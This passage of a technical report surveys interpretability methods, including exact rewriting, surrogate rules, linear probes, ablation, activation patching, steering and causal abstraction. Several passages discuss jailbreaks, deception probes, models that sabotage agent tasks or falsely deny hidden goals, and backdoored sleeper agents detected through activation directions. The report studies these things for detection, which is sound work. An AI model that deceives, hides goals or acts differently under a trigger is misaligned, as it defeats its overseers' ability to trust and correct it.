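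Attention doesn't produce linear regions, even in a transformer with ReLU neurons, because a head multiplies its values by attention weights that also depend on the input. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found a different exact rewriting for small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, leaving out biases and layer normalization.

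Path expansion relies on the fact that every layer keeps the stream and adds to it. Expanding (1 + a)(1 + b) gives 1 + a + b + ab. If a and b are heads in successive layers, the four terms are four paths from the input tokens to the output scores. One path skips both heads, two go through one head each, and the last goes through a and then b. The model's output scores are the sum of the contributions from all the paths.

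Writing the network out exactly works well for a model with one layer. The path that skips the attention heads depends only on the current token, so it can learn simple pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds another path, which can be written as two tables. One table gives how strongly any token attends to any earlier token, and the other gives how the earlier token changes the scores for the next one. Together they amount to rules such as "if 'Eiffel' came earlier and the current token is 'in', then 'Paris' is more likely". Elhage and colleagues could study the paths separately, like the terms of a regression. But with GPT-3's vocabulary, each table would have about 2.5 billion entries.

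The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each of GPT-3's 96 layers, a path can go through one of the 96 heads or skip them all, which makes 97 options. Even without the MLPs, there are 97^96 paths, or about 10^191.

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a table of its output for every possible 20-token prompt would need 50,257^20 entries, or about 10^94. The full expansion's list of paths is longer than this table, and longer than the equivalent table for any prompt length up to 40 tokens.

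Most of the paths presumably contribute almost nothing, and researchers who trace circuits try to find the few that matter for one behaviour. The paths also lack fixed coefficients, because the attention proportions along each path change with the text and, from the second layer on, depend on what earlier heads have added to the stream.

### An equation for a single prompt

If we fix the prompt, these proportions become constants. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) used this to write a whole language model as a separate linear equation for each input.

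The trick is to freeze part of each non-linear step. Some current models use a function called Swish, which multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that itself depends on x. At x = 2 that number is 0.881, and the output is 1.762. If we hold 0.881 constant, we get the linear function 0.881x, which is exactly right at x = 2. At x = −2, however, it gives −1.762, whereas Swish gives −0.238. Golden froze the attention proportions, the rescaling factors and the non-linear part of the neurons' functions in this way. The model's final vector then becomes

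y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where each x is the starting vector of one token and each J is a table of coefficients.

Golden tested this on models up to a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The equation reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at standard numerical precision. For Llama 3.2 3B, each J has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so the equation for an eight-token prompt has about 75 million coefficients.

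However, Golden found that a few directions in each table account for most of its effect, and that some of them correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions included "most", the word the model predicted. Other directions had no clear relation to the prompt, and the directions for early layers were unintelligible.

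The equation's accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears, because we can always write one output as a coefficient times one non-zero input. If a model turns 3 into 12, then 12 = 4 × 3, whatever the model's rule is. Golden's coefficients come from the model's own weights, so they are more informative than arbitrary ones, but they are valid for only one prompt. Golden notes that they would be extremely different even a short distance from that prompt.

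They also don't mean what regression coefficients usually mean. In the Swish example, a small increase in x at 2 raises the output by about 1.09 per unit, not 0.881, because the frozen part would change too. The equation correctly describes how the model's numbers added up for this prompt, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if we changed a word.

### Fitting simpler rules to the outputs

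The exact forms are either too long to read or valid for too few inputs. The alternative is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that only approximates the network's behaviour.

Researchers have tried for decades to write networks out exactly or replace them with extracted rules. Barez and colleagues recount that in the 1990s some researchers described recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, as finite-state automata. These are machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In 1996 Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. It treats the network's answers as the correct labels and can generate extra inputs when a branch has too few examples to choose a good test. Other methods also use the network's internal structure. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of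 Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes one by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules from each layer.

LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time. LIME creates variations of an input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model, such as a linear regression, to the results. For |x1 − x2| at the point (7, 2), variations close to the point give the right coefficients, 1 and −1, but variations spread evenly over the range from 0 to 10 give coefficients of zero, as in the regression above. The explanation can therefore depend on how far from the input the user lets the variations spread.

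SHAP divides the difference between an output and the average output among the inputs. At (7, 2) the output is 5 and the average is 3.33, a difference of 1.67. If we learn first that x1 is 7, the expected output falls to 2.9, and learning that x2 is 2 then raises it to 5. In the opposite order, the expected output rises to 3.4 and then to 5. Averaging each input's effect over the two orders gives 0.58 for x1 and 1.08 for x2. Both values are positive, even though a small increase in x2 at this point would lower the output. The values are still correct, because they explain why the output is above average, but they are easy to misread as coefficients.

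Monke and colleagues found similar problems when they compared LIME and SHAP with their exact tree for |x|. SHAP's values had the right shape but were offset by a constant, because SHAP measures from the average output. LIME's values formed plateaus or a smooth curve, depending on its settings.

Monke and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to networks and to the equivalent trees, which produce the same outputs. Since both methods rely on a model's outputs, the explanations should have matched, but on classification tasks they differed by between 14% and 277%. The differences probably come from random sampling or the set-up of the test, not from the models. Monke and colleagues suggest that the percentages may be high partly because the average importance values on these tasks are very small.

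### Agreement on a sample

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the proportion of test inputs on which it agrees with the network. If a surrogate agrees with the network on all of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source.

A rule's fidelity on sampled cases doesn't show how well it matches the network on inputs from another source. Suppose x1 is larger than x2 in every case we sample. The rule y = x1 − x2 then has perfect fidelity to our two-neuron network on those cases, but at (2, 7) the rule gives −5 and the network gives 5. Sampling more cases from the same source wouldn't reveal the error.

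The network's internal structure does reveal it, because the right-hand neuron was never on in the sample and its weights show which inputs would turn it on. In ReLU networks, we can also use the internal structure to show that a rule holds for inputs nobody has tested. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if two inputs have the same on-off pattern, every input on the straight line between them has it too, so the same equation applies to all of them. Comparing outputs can't establish this, however many points we check. The proof doesn't extend to current language models, because their attention and smooth functions don't produce regions with a shared on-off pattern.

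Adding rules to a surrogate can improve its fidelity but makes it harder to read. According to *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026), surrogates of highly complex models tend to lose faithfulness unless they become complex themselves or cover only a small area. The exact tree is the extreme case, with perfect fidelity and millions of nodes. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is computationally hard in general.

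### Rules tied to internal parts

Sovrano and colleagues use surrogate rules to start a search inside the model. Their method, MechaRule, looks for individual channels, which are single entries in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. The researchers call these channels neurons, but elsewhere in this report "neuron" means a hidden unit.

For arithmetic, the method works roughly as follows:

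1. A language model compares problems that the target model gets right and wrong, and proposes conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3".
2. A rule-extraction program combines the useful conditions into if-then rules that separate the successes from the failures.
3. The method replaces a whole group of channels with baseline values, such as their averages. If this changes enough answers, it splits the group and repeats the test until it reaches single channels.
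4. For each channel it finds, it extracts another rule, which predicts the problems on which replacing that channel will change the answer.

In comparisons with an exhaustive search, testing channels in groups found 97% of the channels with the largest effects and took about 2% of the work. The method can miss a channel whose effect doesn't show up when the whole group is replaced.

Sovrano and colleagues ran MechaRule on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested it on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They found 1,749 channels that measurably affected the model's behaviour. For only 399 of these (23%), the extracted rule had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the actual effect on new test cases, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

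Replacing all the channels found for a task removed at least 97.6% of the model's correct arithmetic answers or successful jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the channels matter, but the result would be the same whether or not anyone had found rules for them.

The successful rules are also narrower than those of a full surrogate, because they predict when a channel matters, not what the model will answer. Like the labels on Llama 3's arithmetic neurons, they don't describe how the model computes the answer. The researchers checked each rule on a sample of test problems, so its accuracy on very different problems is unknown, even though the rule refers to a specific part of the model.

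## Probing: what can be predicted from internal states

Researchers can also set aside a model's overall behaviour and ask whether its activations contain one particular piece of information. To find out, they train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the information from the activations. Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations differ between true and false statements. We would do the following:

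1. Write several thousand statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label each one true or false.
2. Run the language model on each statement and save the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Fit an equation that predicts the label from the saved vector.
4. Test the equation on new statements, including some of a different kind, such as statements about chemistry or statements that contain "not".

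The standard equation is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the saved vector, w is a list of coefficients of the same length, b is a constant and p is the predicted probability that the statement is true. The dot means we multiply each number in h by its coefficient and add the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. If h had only three numbers, say (2, −1, 0.5), and w were (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b were 0.2, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.7, and p would be about 0.85.

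Probes of this kind can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. After some preprocessing of the activations, it classified 94% of the test statements correctly.

### A regression on unnamed variables

A probe is a regression equation like the one for house prices, and we can print its coefficients. A probe on GPT-3's residual stream would have 12,288 coefficients and a constant. But its variables would be the same unnamed numbers that GPT-3's neurons take as input.

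A single coefficient of the probe may not mean anything by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its individual axes. We could rotate every vector in the stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with the same outputs. The rotation would change the probe's coefficients but not its direction relative to the model's other vectors, so researchers interpret the direction of w rather than its individual coefficients.

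This practice relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If the hypothesis is true of a concept, multiplying an activation by the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation should change the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, every concept works like this, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

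h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, and each α is the strength of that direction for the current input. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes on many models and concepts as support for the weak version. They consider the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The circles that models use for addition are a counterexample to the strong version. On a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, final digits 1 and 9 sit at 36° and 324°. Both angles have a cosine of 0.81, so the cosine direction can't distinguish them, and the model needs two dimensions to represent the digit. Linear probes could still detect all ten digits perfectly, using one probe per digit, because a straight line can separate each digit's point from the other nine. Someone who saw only the probes might wrongly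 conclude that the model has ten separate digit features instead of one circle.

Some concepts also seem to involve many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones. They then removed the direction it had found, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. They found about 20 directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It's unclear how many represent deception itself, because later probes can pick up tone or anything else that differs between the two sets of arguments.

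### Why high accuracy can mislead

A linear probe with enough coefficients can fit meaningless labels. If three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate the red points from the blue ones however we colour them. The same is true of 12,289 points in 12,288 dimensions, with a hyperplane in place of the line, provided that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment like three points on a line.

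Suppose we save 5,000 activations from GPT-3 and label each one by tossing a coin. The probe fits these labels if w · h + b equals 1 for every head and −1 for every tail. This gives 5,000 equations with 12,289 unknowns, which have a solution if the activations are in general position. The probe would then be right about all 5,000 examples but no better than chance on new ones, which is why researchers report accuracy on data kept out of training.

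Good results on new examples can also mislead if the examples resemble the training data too closely. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed on simple negations. A probe might have learned whether the words in a statement often occur together, in which case it would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for probes that estimate how likely a model is to answer correctly. They worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same subject area, but not consistently when the subject changed, for example from factual questions to mathematics.

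The information a probe finds may also be available from the text alone. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used a linear probe to predict which of an AI agent's calls to external tools depend on earlier calls. The probe had an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only surface clues, such as word overlap, tool names and the position of the calls, scored 0.830. The activations did add something, but much less than the 0.869 alone suggests.

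### Control tasks and simple probes

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's ability to memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model older than GPT-3, with probes that predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's vector for that word. Their control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same in all contexts, so "run" might always count as an adjective.

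A probe can do well on the control task, even though the task contains no grammar, by recognising each word and memorising its label. This works because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
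| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

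Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one appears to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe with both the grammatical task and the control task.

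Selectivity is based on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe, since the model can't have learned newly invented labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a probing method that uses prompts. The method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Part of the problem is that a model's vectors contain the identity of each word, which is most of what the control task requires. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing similar probes than as an absolute score.

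Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether an internal state from the model's written reasoning would recover the answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved this shortcut but removed any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

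The usual advice is to keep the probe simple. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. They also describe Voita and Titov's proposal to score a probe's accuracy and complexity together, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

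### Removing the information

Even a simple, selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted, and the language model may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model used the information by deleting what a probe had found and checking whether the model got worse at its own task.

To delete a direction w from an activation h, we subtract the part of h that lies along it:

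h_new = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the new activation is (0, 4), and the probe's total is now the same for every input. The same information might also be readable by another probe along a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

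They applied this method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. The results for two properties show why probe accuracy is a poor guide to use:

- A probe could read detailed part-of-speech labels with 89.5% accuracy. After Elazar and colleagues deleted this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 12.3%.
- A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information left word prediction slightly better than before, at 94.2% instead of 94.0%.

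Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from deletion, although six is a small sample. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so that the final vectors contain only what is left over. In this version of the test, the input also included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid that word, deleting the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

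The large effect for parts of speech is unreliable, because deleting so many directions can destroy a vector regardless of what they represent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to delete 765 directions to remove the detailed part-of-speech labels from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 numbers. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%. In the original study, random deletions had done less damage than targeted ones, so its result looked sound at the time.

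Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then used a gentler method that deletes one direction per label, based on the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. Deleting 45 directions this way reduced word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but the loss is about 29 percentage points, far below the original 82.

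A null result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that a model may store the same information in several places, so deleting one copy may not hurt its performance, even if it normally uses that copy.

### Taking a truth probe apart

*Amnesic Probing* treated everything a probe finds as one piece of information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) divided a probe's direction into smaller parts to see which affect the model's answers.

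In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model, answered "True" or "False" to 1,600 factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors. The prompt told it to respond incorrectly. At layer 20, a truth probe based on the method of Bürger and colleagues separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe into parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors, which they call features, from a learned dictionary. Their dictionary had 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and separately by how much a small change in each would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

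The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though chance alone would produce an overlap of about 2 in the top 200. The researchers then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random groups flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions hadn't simply broken it.

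The gap was narrower in a stricter test, where the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. Deleting the features on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, while deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

The paper's title is stronger than its findings, because the probe's direction does affect the model. Deleting the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The features closest to that direction do not necessarily produce this effect, since a feature can line up well with the probe but matter little because it is rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, taking activity into account. Deleting them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as deleting the whole direction.

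The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True", which is a narrower role than the name "truth probe" implies.

Tiwari and colleagues left an ordinary logistic regression out of their main analysis because the features with the largest coefficients changed with the penalty they put on large coefficients. The probe's accuracy on its training data stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty, but at the strongest penalty only about 4 of the top 30 features were the same as with no penalty. As with floor area and number of rooms in the house equation, many sets of coefficients fit almost equally well, so we can't use accuracy to choose which set to interpret.

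The study covers one model, one layer, one dictionary and mainly one task. A side test in Qwen3-8B, on a probe for cheating in code, failed because the dictionary captured only 26% of the probe's signal. How often the result holds elsewhere is therefore unknown.

### Probes on large models

Probing scales much better than exact rewriting, because the probe reads only activations that the model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to detect conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained the probes only on texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

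The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But when McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of harmless conversations would trigger a false alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and flag 999 harmless ones. The researchers recommend using the probe as a first filter, and found that as few as 32 training examples from a new setting improved it considerably.

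More recent probes are larger and trained on more data. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model believes are false. They probed models including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest model in any of these studies. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on sabotage by AI agents, which is very unlike most of the training data. They also compared two models that denied having a hidden goal in the same words, one falsely and one truthfully, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. The activations must therefore contain information that the text doesn't. However, this probe is itself a small transformer, so we can't read its rule from its coefficients as we can with a linear probe.

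In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. While the model was still writing out its reasoning, the probes predicted which of four options it would eventually choose. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, they could often predict the answer near the start, long before the written reasoning revealed it. The probes also worked on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions they hadn't been trained on, but there their accuracy began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

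Boppana and colleagues checked the probes by cutting the model's reasoning short and making it answer immediately. On MMLU, answers forced early in the reasoning also matched the model's eventual choice. The model could already produce these answers, so it is unlikely that the probes were working them out themselves.

### What a successful probe shows

Ordinary linear probes failed on the DeepSeek-R1 task, with accuracy near chance at every layer. The probes that worked combined activations from many tokens, weighting some more than others. If Boppana and colleagues had tried only linear probes, they might have concluded that the model hadn't settled on an answer. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

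If a probe succeeds under suitable controls, the activations contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to compare layers, detect sensitive information and suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the activations.

A direction in a model's activations can serve as a warning signal even if the model never uses it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. The researchers took the average activation when the model answered "yes" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted the average when it answered "no". The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with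 an AUROC above 0.99, although none of the examples used to find it contained the trigger. But MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it, and a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might be harder to catch.

Probes also can't provide a complete list of what a model represents, because researchers have to choose a property and label examples of it before they can train a probe. A thousand successful probes would establish that a thousand chosen properties are present, but wouldn't show how many others the model has.

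## Testing causes by changing internal states

Researchers can test whether a language model uses the information in its activations by changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. For example, Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from BERT's activations. The main methods are ablation, which removes a component's contribution; activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another prompt; and steering, which adds a chosen vector.

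### Ablation

An ablation replaces a component's activation a, such as the output of one attention head, with a value ã that doesn't depend on the current text. Its effect on input x is

effect = s(x, with ã in place of a) − s(x)

where s is usually the model's score for the token it ranked highest before the change. There are three common choices for ã:

- zero ablation: ã = 0
- mean ablation: ã = the average of a over many texts
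- resampled ablation: ã = a(x′), the component's activation on another text x′

The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on every text, and each unit of activation adds 2 points to a token's score. Zero ablation lowers the score by about 10 points, which makes the neuron look important. Mean ablation changes almost nothing, because the neuron adds about the same amount on every text.

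Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value that the later layers never normally receive. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all texts and at 10 on the rest, its average is 5. Resampling uses only values that occur in practice, but the result depends on which text they come from. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation in *The Hydra Effect* and found that the effect varied substantially between them.

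### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one relevant way. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt and swaps in one of the saved activations.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of". We patch the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name and get these (invented) scores:

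| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Corrupted, with patch | 12 | 10 | 2 |

The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.6

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this formula to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. In our example, the corrupted prompt makes "Rome" about 55 times as likely as "Paris", and the patch makes "Paris" about 7 times as likely as "Rome".

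One component can feed into another, so the shares for different components needn't add up to 100%, and the layer's 60% share doesn't mean that it stores 60% of the fact. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. The correct answer to both of ours is a city, so the test can't detect the components that make the model answer with a city rather than something else.

Patching can also go in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If either of two heads can supply "Paris" on its own, patching one clean head into the corrupted run restores the answer, but corrupting one head in the clean run doesn't change it. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Patching from clean to corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient, while patching from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary.

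A full search requires one run per component (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Testing all of GPT-3's heads and MLP layers takes 9,312 runs for a single token position and pair of prompts. Researchers often use attribution patching, a faster approximation, to find promising candidates and then check those with exact patches.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to an activation h:

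h_new = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly v is applied. A common choice for v is the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. If adding v makes refusals more common and subtracting it makes them rarer, v gives us some control over refusal.

It is harder to show that the model has an internal variable for refusal. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that v may combine several concepts, that other vectors may work equally well, and that the change may bypass the computation the model normally performs. They suggest testing whether v works on different kinds of text and leaves other behaviour unchanged.

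### Causal abstraction

A patch can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. To test a claim about a whole procedure, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method based on causal abstraction, a theory of how a detailed causal model relates to a simpler one.

The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task and matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations. To test this match, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which runs the algorithm on one input, called the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, called the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether the two outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they agree.

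According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), an algorithm is a faithful abstraction of a network only if two procedures give the same result. We can change the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's variables, or translate first and then change the algorithm.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers prompted the model to answer "Yes" only if an amount fell between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. One candidate algorithm separately checks whether the amount is above the lower price and whether it is below the upper price, then answers "Yes" if both are true.

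Suppose the base question is whether $9.50 falls between $1.30 and $8.55. The amount passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so the answer is "No". The source question is whether $3.50 falls between $2.00 and $7.00, and that amount passes both checks. Copying only the result of the upper check from the source changes the algorithm's answer for the base to "Yes", while copying only the result of the lower check leaves it at "No". Alpaca should give the same answers after the corresponding swaps.

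The difficulty is finding the part of Alpaca's activations that corresponds to each check, since it may not line up with individual entries. Wu and colleagues had a training program learn a rotation R of the 4,096-number activation, and a mask m that marks which of the rotated numbers to swap:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_base + m ∘ Rh_source]

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. In two dimensions, R might turn an activation into the sum and difference of its entries (ignoring a scaling factor). If the base is (3, 1) and the source is (1, 5), their sums are 4 and 6. Replacing only the base's sum with the source's gives a sum of 6 and leaves the difference at 2, so the new activation is (4, 2).

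The program adjusted R and m to make Alpaca's answers after a swap match the algorithm's, without changing Alpaca's own weights. R alone has 16.8 million entries. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same kind of swap on Llama, but learns only a few directions instead of a full rotation.

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm's internal variables | Best agreement | Random rotation |
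|---|---|---|
| Lower check only | 90% | about 50% |
| Lower and upper checks | 86% | about 50% |
| Midpoint between the limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Both limits stored as one interval | 72% | about 60% |

The two algorithms based on checks fit much better. The first includes the upper-limit check in its final step, so its fit doesn't imply that Alpaca ignores the upper limit.

The alignment also worked in new settings. An alignment trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached 95% agreement on limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Agreement was 83% both when Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Agreement was still 71% on 1,000 problems that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that the model was performing the same checks but failing to turn them into the right answer.

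### Compensation after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues found that ablation can make a component look less important than it is. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured importance in two ways. A component's direct effect is how much its own addition to the residual stream contributes to the output score when all other components are held at their usual values. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes how later components respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large.

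When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, later layers compensated. Another attention layer further on often contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and they lowered it less when the ablated layer stopped promoting that token. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 10 points would lower the score by only 3.

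An earlier study found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they came from training with dropout. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They speculate that training sometimes damages components, which would favour networks with backups, but they did not test this.

Ablating components one at a time can therefore miss both a component and its backup. Some methods for decomposing weights look for the most damaging combination of ablations instead.

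Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity between adjacent contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. If two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added.

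Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest this helps explain why steering often needs a very large α, since the next layer may remove part of the added vector. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so not all transformers have it.

### Dormant pathways

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route the network never normally uses. Suppose a network has one input x and three neurons. The first and third neurons copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is

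y = 0 × n₁ + 2 × n₂ + 1 × n₃

so y always equals x. Only the third neuron does any work. The first has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is never active.

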